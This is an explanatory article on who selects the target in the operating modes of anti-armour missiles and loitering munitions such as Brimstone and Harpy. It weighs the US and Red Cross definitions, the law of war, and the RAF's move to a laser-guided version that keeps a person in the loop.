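# Autonomous and semi-autonomous modes in anti-armour missiles and loitering munitions

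## Who selects the target in each operating mode

Anti-armour missiles are guided weapons for destroying tanks and other armoured vehicles. Loitering munitions are expendable armed aircraft that can wait over an area before they attack. Both carry a seeker, the sensor and software that find and follow a target. On some models, the crew can either select a tank for the missile to attack or mark off an area and leave the seeker to find a tank there. Britain's Brimstone missile has a radar mode that searches this way, and Israel's Harpy loitering munition searches for radar transmitters.

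The United States has had weapons that home on a target unaided for eight decades, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2021). It traces them back to the Bat, a radar-guided anti-ship glide bomb that saw combat in 1945, and a homing weapon called Fido. The dispute today is mostly about who chooses the target. Since 2014, states have held discussions under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) about weapons that make this choice themselves.

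A munition "selects" a target only in the sense that its software compares sensor data with a stored pattern, called the target profile, and steers the munition towards a match. A profile might describe the radar reflection of a tank or the signal emitted by an air-defence radar.

### One attack in three modes

Suppose a missile crew has orders to stop enemy armour, and a vehicle stands at the edge of a wood some kilometres away. A person or a machine must search the ground, identify the vehicle, select it for attack, approve the attack and guide the missile to it.

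In operator-guided mode, a person steers the munition or marks the target until impact. With semi-active laser guidance, for example, a soldier or aircraft crew shines a laser on the vehicle and the missile homes on the reflected light. In semi-autonomous mode, a person selects the vehicle and the munition guides itself to it. In autonomous mode, the munition selects the object it strikes, within limits that a person set before launch. The main limit is usually the search area, the ground within which the munition may look for targets. The modes are settings, and one missile may have more than one.

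| Step | Operator-guided mode | Semi-autonomous mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A person scans the ground through a sight or camera | A person scans; software may point out candidates | A person sets the search area; the seeker scans it |
| Identification | A person judges what the object is | A person judges, sometimes with a suggestion from software | The seeker compares the object with the target profile |
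| Selection | A person picks the object | A person picks the object | The munition takes an object that matches the profile |
| Approval | A person approves the attack on that object | A person approves the attack on that object, before launch or over a link in flight | A person approves the launch without knowing which object the munition will strike |
| Flight to impact | A person steers, or keeps the laser on the target | The munition homes by itself | The munition homes by itself |
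| Calling off the attack | A person can steer away or move the laser spot | Possible only with a link and an abort function | Possible only with a link and an abort function |

Semi-autonomous and autonomous attacks look the same in the last stretch of flight, so footage of the impact does not show which mode the crew used. The modes differ earlier, when the target is selected. In an autonomous attack, a person approves a place, a period and a target profile, and the weapon selects the particular vehicle during its search.

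In semi-autonomous mode, software may also find vehicles, rank them and show the operator the most likely target. The mode remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator makes the selection, though an operator with a few seconds and a poor picture may add little to the decision.

Other writers sort weapons by a human's position relative to a "loop". In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop". With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects its own targets, but the human watches it and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

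### Lock-on and "fire-and-forget"

Lock-on is the moment when a seeker begins to track a particular object. With lock-on before launch, this happens while the missile is still on its launcher. The gunner of an American Javelin sees the tank in the sight, places the tracking frame around it, waits for the seeker to hold it and fires. The gunner therefore selects the specific tank before firing.

With lock-on after launch, the missile acquires its target in flight. Crews need this when a hill hides the tank or when the tank is beyond the seeker's range. Either a person or the missile may select the target. The operator of an Israeli Spike missile can watch the picture from its nose camera and mark a tank while the missile is in flight. A laser-guided missile can fly out first and pick up the laser spot later. In both cases a person still points to the target. But a missile may also fly to its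 search area, switch on its seeker and lock on to the first object that fits the target profile, without a person choosing that particular object.

The term "fire-and-forget" also leaves unclear who selects the target. It means that the munition needs no help from the launcher after release, so the crew can take cover or turn to another target. It covers both a missile locked on a tank in the gunner's sight and a missile that searches for tanks on arrival. The Congressional Research Service classes fire-and-forget weapons as semi-autonomous because they go to targets that humans have identified. That is right for Javelin, but it is right for a missile that searches only if a person's earlier choice of target still determines what the missile attacks once its seeker switches on.

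### The American and Red Cross definitions

The most detailed public attempt to deal with this problem is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has activated it, can choose targets and attack them with no "further intervention by an operator". Weapons that an operator can watch and override also count. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

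One definition is based on what the weapon can do, and the other on what its users intend. A missile that can find tanks by itself fits the wording of both if its users intend to fire it only at tanks they have already chosen.

The department counts homing munitions that are fire-and-forget or lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if they "rely on TTPs to maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its "acquisition basket" are ones an operator has already chosen. TTPs are tactics, techniques and procedures, the military's drilled ways of doing things. The acquisition basket is the space in which the seeker can pick up a target. Human selection can therefore depend on timing and aim. If the crew knows where the chosen tank is and the basket is small, the seeker should find only that tank. The department does not state how probable this has to be.

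The operator may also select a "specific target group", meaning a discrete set of potential targets. The department's examples include "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft". For example, the tanks now crossing a certain bridge are a specific target group, but any tank of a given model in the district is not.

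The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, described autonomous weapon systems in its 2021 position as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person activates or launches the weapon, information from its sensors triggers a strike when it matches a generalised target profile. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The ICRC accompanies this definition with proposals for a treaty, but the definition covers weapons it would allow as well as ones it would ban.

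The ICRC's wording has no equivalent of the American clause on procedures. A crew's confidence that only the right tanks are in the seeker's acquisition basket may make an attack safer, but under the ICRC's test the sensor match still triggers the strike. The two texts also differ on mines, which the Department of Defense directive excludes. The ICRC's wording, read literally, covers a mine that goes off when a vehicle's signature matches its sensor settings. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided and wire-guided ones.

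### Which weapons need senior review

If the United States classifies a weapon as an autonomous weapon system, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins, and a slightly different trio must approve it again before it goes into service. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends or, if it cannot, will break off or ask an operator for further input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. In War on the Rocks, a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive calls the review a simple checklist based on rules that already existed.

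The Congressional Research Service points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government uses this phrase to mean human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive does not require manual control of the weapon in flight.

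Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people. Another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. A missile sent to find and attack tanks qualifies for neither. It is exempt only if it is a semi-autonomous weapon with no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The department states expressly that weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes need review.

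That leaves a doubt about latent autonomous modes, meaning an ability to select targets that is built into a weapon but switched off or barred by policy. One question in the directive's flow chart is whether a weapon is "only intended to be used" semi-autonomously. A programme office could answer yes for a missile that has a search mode in its software if standing orders forbid using that mode. The rule on weapons with both modes suggests the answer should be no. This stricter reading seems better because the rule is the operative text and the chart is an aid to reading it, but the wording does not settle the question.

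In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense also required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets for themselves if communications failed. The corresponding paragraph in the 2023 version omits this requirement. However, a drone designed to choose a new target when its radio link drops would still have an autonomous mode, so it would need senior review.

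Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban on such weapons, cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after the 2023 revision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since required notice of any waiver and an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

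On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered another update of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, with reviews to follow every year. (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The memorandum favours faster adoption of AI but also calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A missile with no radio link allows neither after launch, so it might not meet that standard if the drafters apply it to munitions.

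In mid-August 2026 the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed 3000.09 with its January 2023 date and no recorded change. The 2023 wording was therefore in force at least until then, but a later reissue could alter both the definitions and the review rule. By law the department must notify the defence committees of Congress of any change within 30 days and explain it.

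The order drew questions from Congress (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026) and prompted proposals for what the new text should contain. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes a broader change that would count the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, whatever munition delivers the strike.

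### A missile sent after a tank column

A case near the boundary can test both definitions. A drone crew reports eight enemy tanks driving along a road. Ten minutes later, a missile arrives, switches on its seeker and attacks one of them. The launch crew never saw the column, and nobody chose which tank the missile would attack.

The attack on the eight tanks may well be semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, because an operator selected that particular formation, even though the missile determines which of the eight to hit. CNAS describes two-stage munitions that work the same way. A carrier releases submunitions over a group of targets that human operators have selected, and each submunition then picks its own target within the group.

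In ten minutes at 30 kilometres an hour, the column can travel 5 kilometres. It may have turned off the road, and a different tank company may have come up behind it. The seeker's target profile cannot distinguish these eight tanks from any others, so only time and place connect the missile to the formation that the operator selected. That connection is good when the report is fresh, the road is otherwise empty and the search area is small. If the report is old, the crew has to widen the search area to have much chance of finding anything, and at some point the order in effect becomes "attack any tank around here". The operator has then selected a class of target rather than a particular formation, and the attack is autonomous, although neither the missile nor its software has changed.

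The directive requires commanders to ensure that crews do not use a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. If the department had accepted the missile only as a semi-autonomous weapon, sending it to hunt for any tank in the valley would break this rule. But a commander would have to notice the breach, and the directive sets no numerical limits on the age of a target report or the size of the seeker's acquisition basket.

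The missile is autonomous under the ICRC's definition whether the report is fresh or old. A match between sensor data and a general target profile triggers the strike, and the crew does not know which vehicle it will hit or exactly where. An American officer might object that a person chose the column as the target, which has some merit when the column is alone on an open road. An outsider can apply the ICRC's test to the weapon's design without knowing what the crew knew, but the test puts a launch at a formation seen two minutes ago in the same class as a long search across a province. The American test distinguishes these cases, but only by relying on judgements that the crew makes at the time and that others can rarely check.

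### Three rules of the law of war

Other rules determine whether an attack is lawful, and they apply in every mode. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the core of these rules as binding customary law.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only fighters and military objectives. An enemy tank in action is a military objective, while a tractor on the same road is normally a civilian object.

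The proportionality rule forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attack on a tank that would be proportionate in a field can become disproportionate when the tank drives into a market square.

Under the rule of precautions in attack, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

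These duties fall on people, and Directive 3000.09 likewise requires those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to follow the law of war. In operator-guided mode, a person can keep checking the target almost until impact. A crew that sends a missile after the tank column has to make its judgements at launch, about conditions some minutes later on a stretch of road it may not be able to see. If a bus has joined the column by then, the crew can call off the attack only if it still has a current view of the road, a working link and an abort function.

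## The case for an autonomous mode within set limits

Supporters of autonomous modes accept that the crew has to make its judgements at launch, but argue that those judgements can be sound if the crew limits the search to a small area and a short time. If an officer knows that every armoured vehicle in a stretch of open country belongs to the enemy and that no civilians are nearby, the officer does not need to know which vehicle the missile will hit, because any of them is a lawful target. On this view, the existing law of war covers the launch as it would any ordinary attack with an ordinary weapon.

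The case for an autonomous mode depends on a small search area, a narrow target profile and a time limit, which shortens the period for which the crew's information about the area must stay accurate. None of these is enough alone. A small search area offers little protection if the search lasts long enough for a convoy of buses to drive in, and even a perfect profile of a tank does not protect a person standing beside one.

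In *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), the UK Ministry of Defence judged that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully attack on the basis of its own sensor data if someone could show that the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war and satisfied the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when and how its members may use weapons). The ministry expected this to be very hard in general, because distinction and proportionality require judgement. But it thought some autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" where targets are easy to distinguish and there is little clutter (other objects that confuse a sensor). It cited data from Brimstone and from ALARM, a British missile that homes in on radars, as evidence.

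The same doctrine note places legal responsibility on the last person to authorise an activity. This works only if the weapon behaves as that person expects, and the ministry thought predictability would probably fall as missions and surroundings became more complex. That is a good reason for tight limits, since a weapon is less likely to behave unexpectedly during a short search of simple ground. The ministry also wrote that it had no intention of developing systems without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons. It has since withdrawn and replaced the note, which therefore documents British thinking in 2011, not current policy.

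A launch within set limits can also satisfy one well-known account of human control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) concluded in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that such control has three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions to use the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, allow effective control over its use. As worded, none of these requires an operator to pick the individual vehicle, though the second requires the operator to know a good deal about what is in the search area.

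Supporters can also point to long practice. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* says about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the American Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems alongside Harpy-type munitions. But Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft, usually with only seconds to act and with a person watching who can switch them off. Armed forces have clearly accepted that a machine may select targets in those conditions, but this is weaker evidence for a missile that searches for vehicles on the ground. Brimstone is a closer test of that case.

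### The war that Brimstone was meant for

The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted a weapon that could stop large numbers of Soviet tanks on the North German Plain, according to Lake in *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success*. Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, traces the requirement to 1981. It explains that the RAF put so much weight on keeping its aircrew alive because planners assumed a war would end, in NATO's capitulation or the use of nuclear weapons, before Britain could train new crews or take delivery of new aircraft. The same crews would therefore have to fly repeatedly against the same air defences.

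A crew that must find, identify and mark each tank destroys one vehicle at a time and stays within reach of enemy defences for longer. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a squadron leader's briefing to an American industry conference, lists the RAF's requirements, which include a minimal workload for the crew, several kills in one pass, and operation by day or night in any weather. An autonomous mode served all of these requirements and let the crew release a salvo from a distance and turn away.

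The setting also seemed to suit a weapon that recognises armour by its radar reflection. Soviet tank divisions would have advanced in large formations, and a planner could hope that few civilians would be among them. But West Germany was densely populated, and refugees might well have shared the roads with the tanks.

The missile arrived too late for that war. According to CSIS, the government cancelled the programme in 1990, restarted it in 1992 after the Gulf War and brought Brimstone into service on 31 March 2005. It was meant to replace the BL755, a free-fall cluster bomb that scattered bomblets over an area. Think Defence adds that clearing unexploded submunitions after the Gulf War was a major problem and hastened the move away from cluster bombs.

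Supporters draw one of their better arguments from this history. A bomblet falls on whatever is beneath it, and if it fails to explode, it remains a danger to anyone who passes. A missile that strikes only objects resembling armoured vehicles, and destroys itself if it finds none, is clearly better. The argument is much weaker when the alternative is a guided missile aimed at a tank that a person has chosen.

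### What the crew sets before release

Brimstone's original seeker is a 94-gigahertz radar with a wavelength of about 3 millimetres. Waves that short can give a fairly detailed picture of a vehicle, and they work in darkness and bad weather. As the missile flies forward, the radar sweeps the strip of ground ahead, and software compares the reflections with a stored library of targets. Think Defence reports that the seeker can distinguish a tank from a truck, a building or a tree, and can choose the point on the vehicle to hit.

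The RAF could fire the missile in two ways. In direct mode, the pilot uses the aircraft's sight to pick a target before release, which makes the attack semi-autonomous. In indirect mode, used for targets the crew cannot see, the missile flies to a search area and attacks a vehicle it finds there. Mulholland listed the settings the crew enters for an indirect attack. The last column below adds what the crew has to know before each setting can protect anyone.

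| Setting | Effect in flight | What the crew has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Target position | The missile flies towards this point on its autopilot | Where the enemy is, from a recent report |
| Start of search | The seeker looks for targets only from here on, so the missile can pass over friendly troops | Who is on the ground along the way |
| End of search | The missile accepts no target beyond this distance | What lies behind the enemy formation |
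| Self-destruct distance | The missile destroys itself if it has found no target | Where wreckage can fall without harm |
| Attack mode | The missiles of a salvo spread out in a set pattern | Roughly how many vehicles there are, and how they are arranged |

Brimstone's speed limits the time between launch and impact. CSIS gives the original missile a range of 8 to 20 kilometres, and at supersonic speed it covers 20 kilometres in less than a minute. The tank column in the earlier example moves at most 500 metres in that time. If the crew has a live view of the column, its judgement at launch has to remain correct for only about a minute. The missile's speed does little to help if the crew is relying on a report that was already old at launch.

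The crew of an original Brimstone could not control the missile after release. Mulholland named a data link among possible future improvements, which implies that the 2006 missile had none and therefore could not be aborted. The missile self-destructs if it finds no target, but that does not protect a bus that has just pulled up next to a tank the missile has found.

When a crew fires a salvo, the missiles must also be kept from attacking the same vehicle. Mulholland's briefing describes two solutions, both of which the crew sets up before launch. In a column attack, each missile targets a vehicle at a different position in the line, depending on the number of missiles and the order of release. One might target the first vehicle and the next the third. In an area attack, each missile calculates a different patch of ground to search. There is also a point attack, in which all the missiles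 search the same area.

These methods need no radio contact between missiles. But Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, says that the first version of Brimstone had missiles that communicate with each other to avoid attacking the same target. Nothing in Mulholland's briefing supports this. Mulholland lists the data link as a future improvement, which is evidence against Bronk's account, at least for the missile the RAF had in 2006.

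With fixed rules, an officer can work out in advance how a salvo should spread over a known column. The rules can still fail, for instance if one missile's radar misses a vehicle behind trees and miscounts by one. But the crew knows the intended pattern, and a tester can check it on a range.

### The 2005 trials and the salvo near Sebha

The RAF tested Brimstone in 2005. Mulholland reports that the service evaluation covered all attack modes, moving and stationary targets, and both single missiles and salvoes. The RAF fired 22 missiles and 21 hit, about 95 per cent. Think Defence reports 30 hits from 31 missiles in trials at China Lake, California, in October 2005, against targets that included T-72 and M60 tanks, self-propelled guns and armoured personnel carriers. The two counts may overlap.

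According to Think Defence, crews in the China Lake trials designated targets through the head-up display after recognising them by eye, or with a thermal imaging pod. A person had chosen the target on those shots, so the hits show good guidance but are little evidence that the missile can find the right vehicle by itself. Mulholland's statement that the RAF tried every attack mode suggests that some of his 22 missiles had to search for their targets. He does not break the figures down by mode or mention whether civilian vehicles stood among the targets, and a hit rate alone cannot show that a munition would not have attacked them.

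The RAF first used the salvo technique in combat six years later, during NATO's intervention in Libya. On 15 September 2011, Tornado aircraft flew to Sebha, a desert town about 640 kilometres south of Tripoli, after reports that Muammar Gaddafi's troops were shelling civilians there. The British Ministry of Defence published its account the next day in *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011). NATO had located a large concentration of armoured vehicles. The aircraft fired about two dozen Brimstones, using radar guidance to send each missile to a separate target. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire.

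In Lake's reconstruction, two Tornados of No. IX Squadron took part in the attack. The first fired six missiles, the second fired all 12 it carried, and the first then fired its remaining six, for a total of 24. Think Defence quotes a total of 22, including the salvo of 12.

That is about one burning vehicle for every three missiles, far below the hit rate in the trials, but it does not show that the other two thirds missed. The ministry argued that Brimstone's small warhead had probably destroyed or badly damaged other vehicles without setting them on fire. Two missiles may have hit the same vehicle, or some may have found no target and destroyed themselves. There may also have been fewer vehicles than missiles.

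The ministry wrote its account while it was still assessing the damage, and did not give the number of vehicles present, the size of the search areas or the attack mode. It also did not report what happened to the missiles that started no fires, whether the crews could see the vehicles when they fired, or whether every object hit was military. CSIS lists the attack with no reported collateral damage. This is some evidence that there was none, but it is weaker than evidence from a site inspection, which the ministry did not mention.

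Even so, Sebha fits the supporters' description well. The missiles were fired at a concentration of armour that NATO had already found in a thinly populated desert region, and they flew for a short time. Like the attack on the tank column, the salvo could count as semi-autonomous under the American definitions but was autonomous under the Red Cross one. Someone who accepts it as lawful therefore accepts at least one use of an autonomous mode in the Red Cross sense, though not necessarily a search for vehicles that nobody has seen.

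### Harpy and the radar that gives itself away

The argument also extends to Harpy, whose crew may launch it without having seen a target. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it "fully autonomous" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025). The crew sends Harpy towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. They do not aim it at any particular radar or group of radars, as Paul Scharre explains in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014). Harpy circles, searches for radar signals, and dives on a transmitter that meets its programmed criteria.

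Supporters have a strong argument that Harpy's target profile distinguishes military from civilian objects better than a tank's does. A tank has to be told apart from other large metal objects, some of them civilian, by its reflection. Harpy looks for the signal an air-defence radar broadcasts in order to fight. That signal reveals what kind of equipment the radar is, and civilians have no use for a radar that guides missiles. If the enemy switches the radar off, Harpy loses its target, but the radar also stops helping to shoot down aircraft, which is much of what the attacker wanted.

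How safe this is depends on how the matching works, and published descriptions differ. Scharre writes that the radar has to meet set criteria, which suggests a list of hostile types. An airport's radar should then be safe, because its signal is not on the list. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist writing in the International Review of the Red Cross in 2012, said that the weapon checks whether the radar is friendly and attacks if it is not. In that case, an airport's radar would be at risk unless someone had entered it as friendly.

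Sharkey's main objection would stand even if the matching were perfect. He wrote that Harpy cannot tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. The signal its seeker receives carries no information about who is nearby. CNAS's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* notes that the warhead of Harop, a related Israeli munition, would also kill any radar operators close to the antenna. It would kill a passer-by at the same distance too.

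Sharkey treats the school as a problem of distinction, but an enemy air-defence radar normally remains a military objective wherever it stands, so the example bears more on proportionality and precautions in attack. To apply either rule, someone must know that there are children in the building. Supporters would say that knowing this is the commander's job, and that a commander who cannot rule out schools should choose a different search area or weapon.

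That reply is persuasive for a short search of a desert or a stretch of coast, but less so as the search gets longer. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a seller's page, gives a mission length of up to nine hours. Harpy spends some of that time flying to the search area, but its search can still last far longer than Brimstone's minute. Air-defence crews often move their radars to survive, and a radar that was in a field at launch may be in a town by the time Harpy detects it. Harpy could recognise it as easily as before, but the commander's estimate of civilian harm would be hours out of date.

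Scharre draws a similar contrast with the American sensor fuzed weapon, a two-stage bomb that releases small heat-seeking charges over a group of vehicles chosen by the pilot. He notes that its very short flight makes it hard to use in any other way. If a pilot dropped it blindly into an area, it would be selecting its own targets. Harpy can be used this way because it flies for a long time and searches a wide area. For the same reason, a Brimstone fired at a formation in view is closer to the sensor fuzed weapon than to Harpy, although both Brimstone and Harpy pick out their targets from sensor data.

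### How tight the limits have to be

Critics reply that limits on area, time and target type are too easy to satisfy. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for human control of weapons, made this argument against the ministry's doctrine in *Killer Robots* (2013). The group observes that nobody expects an autonomous weapon to operate without a person setting some parameters for its mission. If that were enough, every such weapon would be under human control, and the phrase "human control" would exclude nothing. The group also complains that the ministry gave no guidance on how narrow the target profile or the setting had to be.

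This criticism identifies a real gap. The case for Brimstone depends on a small search area and a recent report, yet the ministry's doctrine contains no figure for either. The software would accept a search area drawn around a village with a tank in it, just as it would accept one drawn around a tank company in the desert. In 2013 the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt told Parliament that the existing law of war was sufficient to regulate such weapons. That position relies on commanders' judgement and on rules of engagement. Article 36 points out that these rules are confidential, as are Britain's legal reviews of new weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot check how strict the limits in force are.

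Article 36's own proposal could permit the Sebha salvo. It would require human control over each individual attack, with enough information about the target area, a positive action to start the attack, and people who answer for the result. Under the proposal, one attack may include several target objects. A salvo at a single concentration of vehicles could meet these conditions if the crews knew enough about the place. A munition that flies for hours and may strike far from any area that anyone has examined would be much less likely to meet them.

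Even *Losing control of our humanity*, a critical article from the Catalan peace research institute ICIP, accepts that a machine can recognise the shape of a tank on a sandy desert plain, though it holds that telling a tank from a truck among trees is very hard. The two sides are therefore closer on the easiest cases than their slogans suggest. They disagree about whether armed forces will keep to those cases without a binding rule.

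British policy has not ruled out this kind of weapon. In 2024 the UK government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapon systems, which it defined as those operating without "context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. A missile whose crew has set its search limits falls outside that definition if setting them counts as appropriate involvement. *Brimstone* (2025), a datasheet from the manufacturer MBDA, still lists a fire-and-forget mode for attacking several targets at once, alongside two modes that use a laser.

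### Why so few armed forces bought them

In 2014 Scharre, who helped to shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, asked why so few armed forces owned a weapon of this kind. One would expect many to own it if it is lawful and useful. Many countries had built automatic systems to protect vehicles from rockets, but Scharre could find only one loitering munition in use that searched a wide area and attacked what it found. This was Harpy, which Israel had sold to a handful of countries. The technology was decades old, so technical difficulty did not explain why such weapons were rare.

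Scharre found part of the answer in the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, a United States Navy weapon of the 1980s that could fly beyond the horizon and search for Soviet ships. The navy retired it in the 1990s, and officers told Scharre that the doctrine for its use had never been well understood. Crews had no good way of knowing where to send it. Scharre remarks that if they had known where a Soviet ship was, they could have used an ordinary homing missile.

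Another American project, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, began in the 1990s as a munition that would loiter and search a wide area. The United States never deployed it, and by 2014 the developers of a newer version had put a person in the loop. Israel Aerospace Industries did the same with Harop and advertises the later *MINI HARPY* (2025) with cameras and an abort function. Scharre thinks armed forces have practical reasons to prefer keeping a person in the loop, because someone who can see the target is less likely to hit friendly troops or civilians, or to waste a scarce and expensive munition.

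He says his account is partly anecdotal, and it describes the market as it stood in 2014. He also allows that a newer munition could overcome the navy's problem by searching for longer, or by watching a border or choke point that the enemy has to pass through. But his example still shows a difficulty with the argument from limits. To draw a small and safe search area, a commander needs good, recent information about what is inside it, and with information that good, the commander can often pick the target directly. Autonomous search is most tempting when the information is poor, which is also when the limits are least reliable.

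Some cases fall between these two. A commander may know where an enemy formation is, and that nothing else is there, but lack the time or a safe position to pick out the vehicles one by one. The RAF expected to face that situation every day in a war in Germany, and the Sebha salvo came close to it. In Iraq and Afghanistan, by contrast, armed men moved among civilians in ordinary vehicles. FlightGlobal reports that Brimstone's radar seeker did not meet the rules of engagement there, and in 2008 the RAF introduced a version with a laser seeker so that a person could positively identify each target.

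## The case for an operator choosing every target, and the redesigns that followed

Rules that require a person to choose each target are based on the limits of what a seeker can detect. In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents drove the same pickup trucks as farmers. A truck was usually a lawful target because of what its occupants were doing, such as unloading a mortar or driving away from an ambush. A pilot or soldier who had watched the truck for some time might know this, but a radar that compares the truck's reflection with a target profile cannot detect it.

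People who want an operator to choose every target argue that even if Brimstone recognises tanks well, that is little help when the enemy has none. They also worry about friendly troops near the target and about who is responsible for a mistake. The RAF ran into these problems within a few years of bringing Brimstone into service, after Britain had spent hundreds of millions of pounds on a missile that could find its own targets.

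### Why the original mode did not suit Iraq and Afghanistan

FlightGlobal (2008) traced the difficulty to Brimstone's radar seeker and fire-and-forget mode, which suited attacks on massed armour but not a counter-insurgency. Even a sharper radar would not distinguish between two identical pickups, one carrying fighters and the other a family. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* makes a similar point by saying that a school bus full of children has much the same radar signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents. Taken literally, that is doubtful, because a bus is far longer than a pickup and Brimstone's radar gives a fairly detailed picture.

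The danger to friendly troops was at least as serious. The Taliban had practically no armour and moved on foot, on motorcycles and in civilian vehicles. Most of the armoured vehicles in Helmand belonged to the coalition or the Afghan army, so a missile that searched a valley there for armour would probably have found a friendly vehicle first. Brimstone's start-of-search setting lets it fly over friendly troops before it starts searching, but this works best when a front line separates them from the enemy, and a patrol under fire from several directions has no such line. Think Defence notes that, long before, a British staff target for replacing the BL755 cluster bomb had sought greater safety for friendly troops in close contact with the enemy.

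Having an operator choose each target also makes it easier to account for a strike. If a person marked the vehicle, an investigator can ask what that person saw and why they took it for the enemy, and can often check the answer against the aircraft's recordings. After an autonomous attack, the investigator can ask whether the search area and target profile were reasonable, and the officer who set them is still responsible, but that will not explain why the missile struck this vehicle and not the one behind it. The difference is smaller when a pilot marks a truck only because a controller on the ground has described it, since the pilot is relying on the controller's judgement. Even then, the controller made a judgement about a particular truck and can be found and questioned.

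Commanders turned such concerns into orders. The rules of engagement are confidential, but it seems safe to conclude that RAF crews in Afghanistan could not send a missile to find its own target. Defense Media Network goes further, reporting that the rules required a "man-in-the-loop" to watch each engagement until the moment of impact, which made fire-and-forget unacceptable. That is probably too broad as a general statement, because British infantry fired Javelin missiles in Afghanistan, and a Javelin gunner has nothing left to do after launch. Lake writes only that the rules were restrictive and that the RAF wanted a weapon with a person in the loop.

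The RAF could in principle have used Brimstone's direct mode, in which the pilot picks the target before release. But the pilot had no control over the missile after release, and could not call it off if a child ran up to the vehicle or the vehicle turned out to be the wrong one. The seeker had also been designed for armoured targets, and the RAF needed a weapon it could fire at a building or at a few men with rifles.

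### The urgent requirement of 2007

Think Defence reports that Alenia Marconi Systems, then responsible for Brimstone's design, had already proposed a laser-guided version to the Ministry of Defence in 2000. The ministry instead bought American Maverick missiles for its Harrier aircraft as an interim anti-tank weapon. British crews used Maverick in the later wars, but its very large warhead was poorly suited to targets in villages.

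In 2007 the RAF issued an urgent operational requirement, a British procedure for quickly equipping forces already on operations. It called for a precision weapon that caused little collateral damage, kept a person in the loop and could hit both static and fast-moving targets. MBDA, which had by then taken over the missile, saw that it could meet the requirement by adding a laser sensor to the existing seeker and revising the software. Lake points out that the RAF also had large stocks of the standard missile to convert.

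MBDA received the development contract on 10 August 2007. The chief of the air staff, Sir Glenn Torpy, officially confirmed the work for the first time in June 2008. Trials followed that autumn, and No. IX Squadron flew the first operational sortie with the new missile over Iraq on 18 December, 16 months after the contract.

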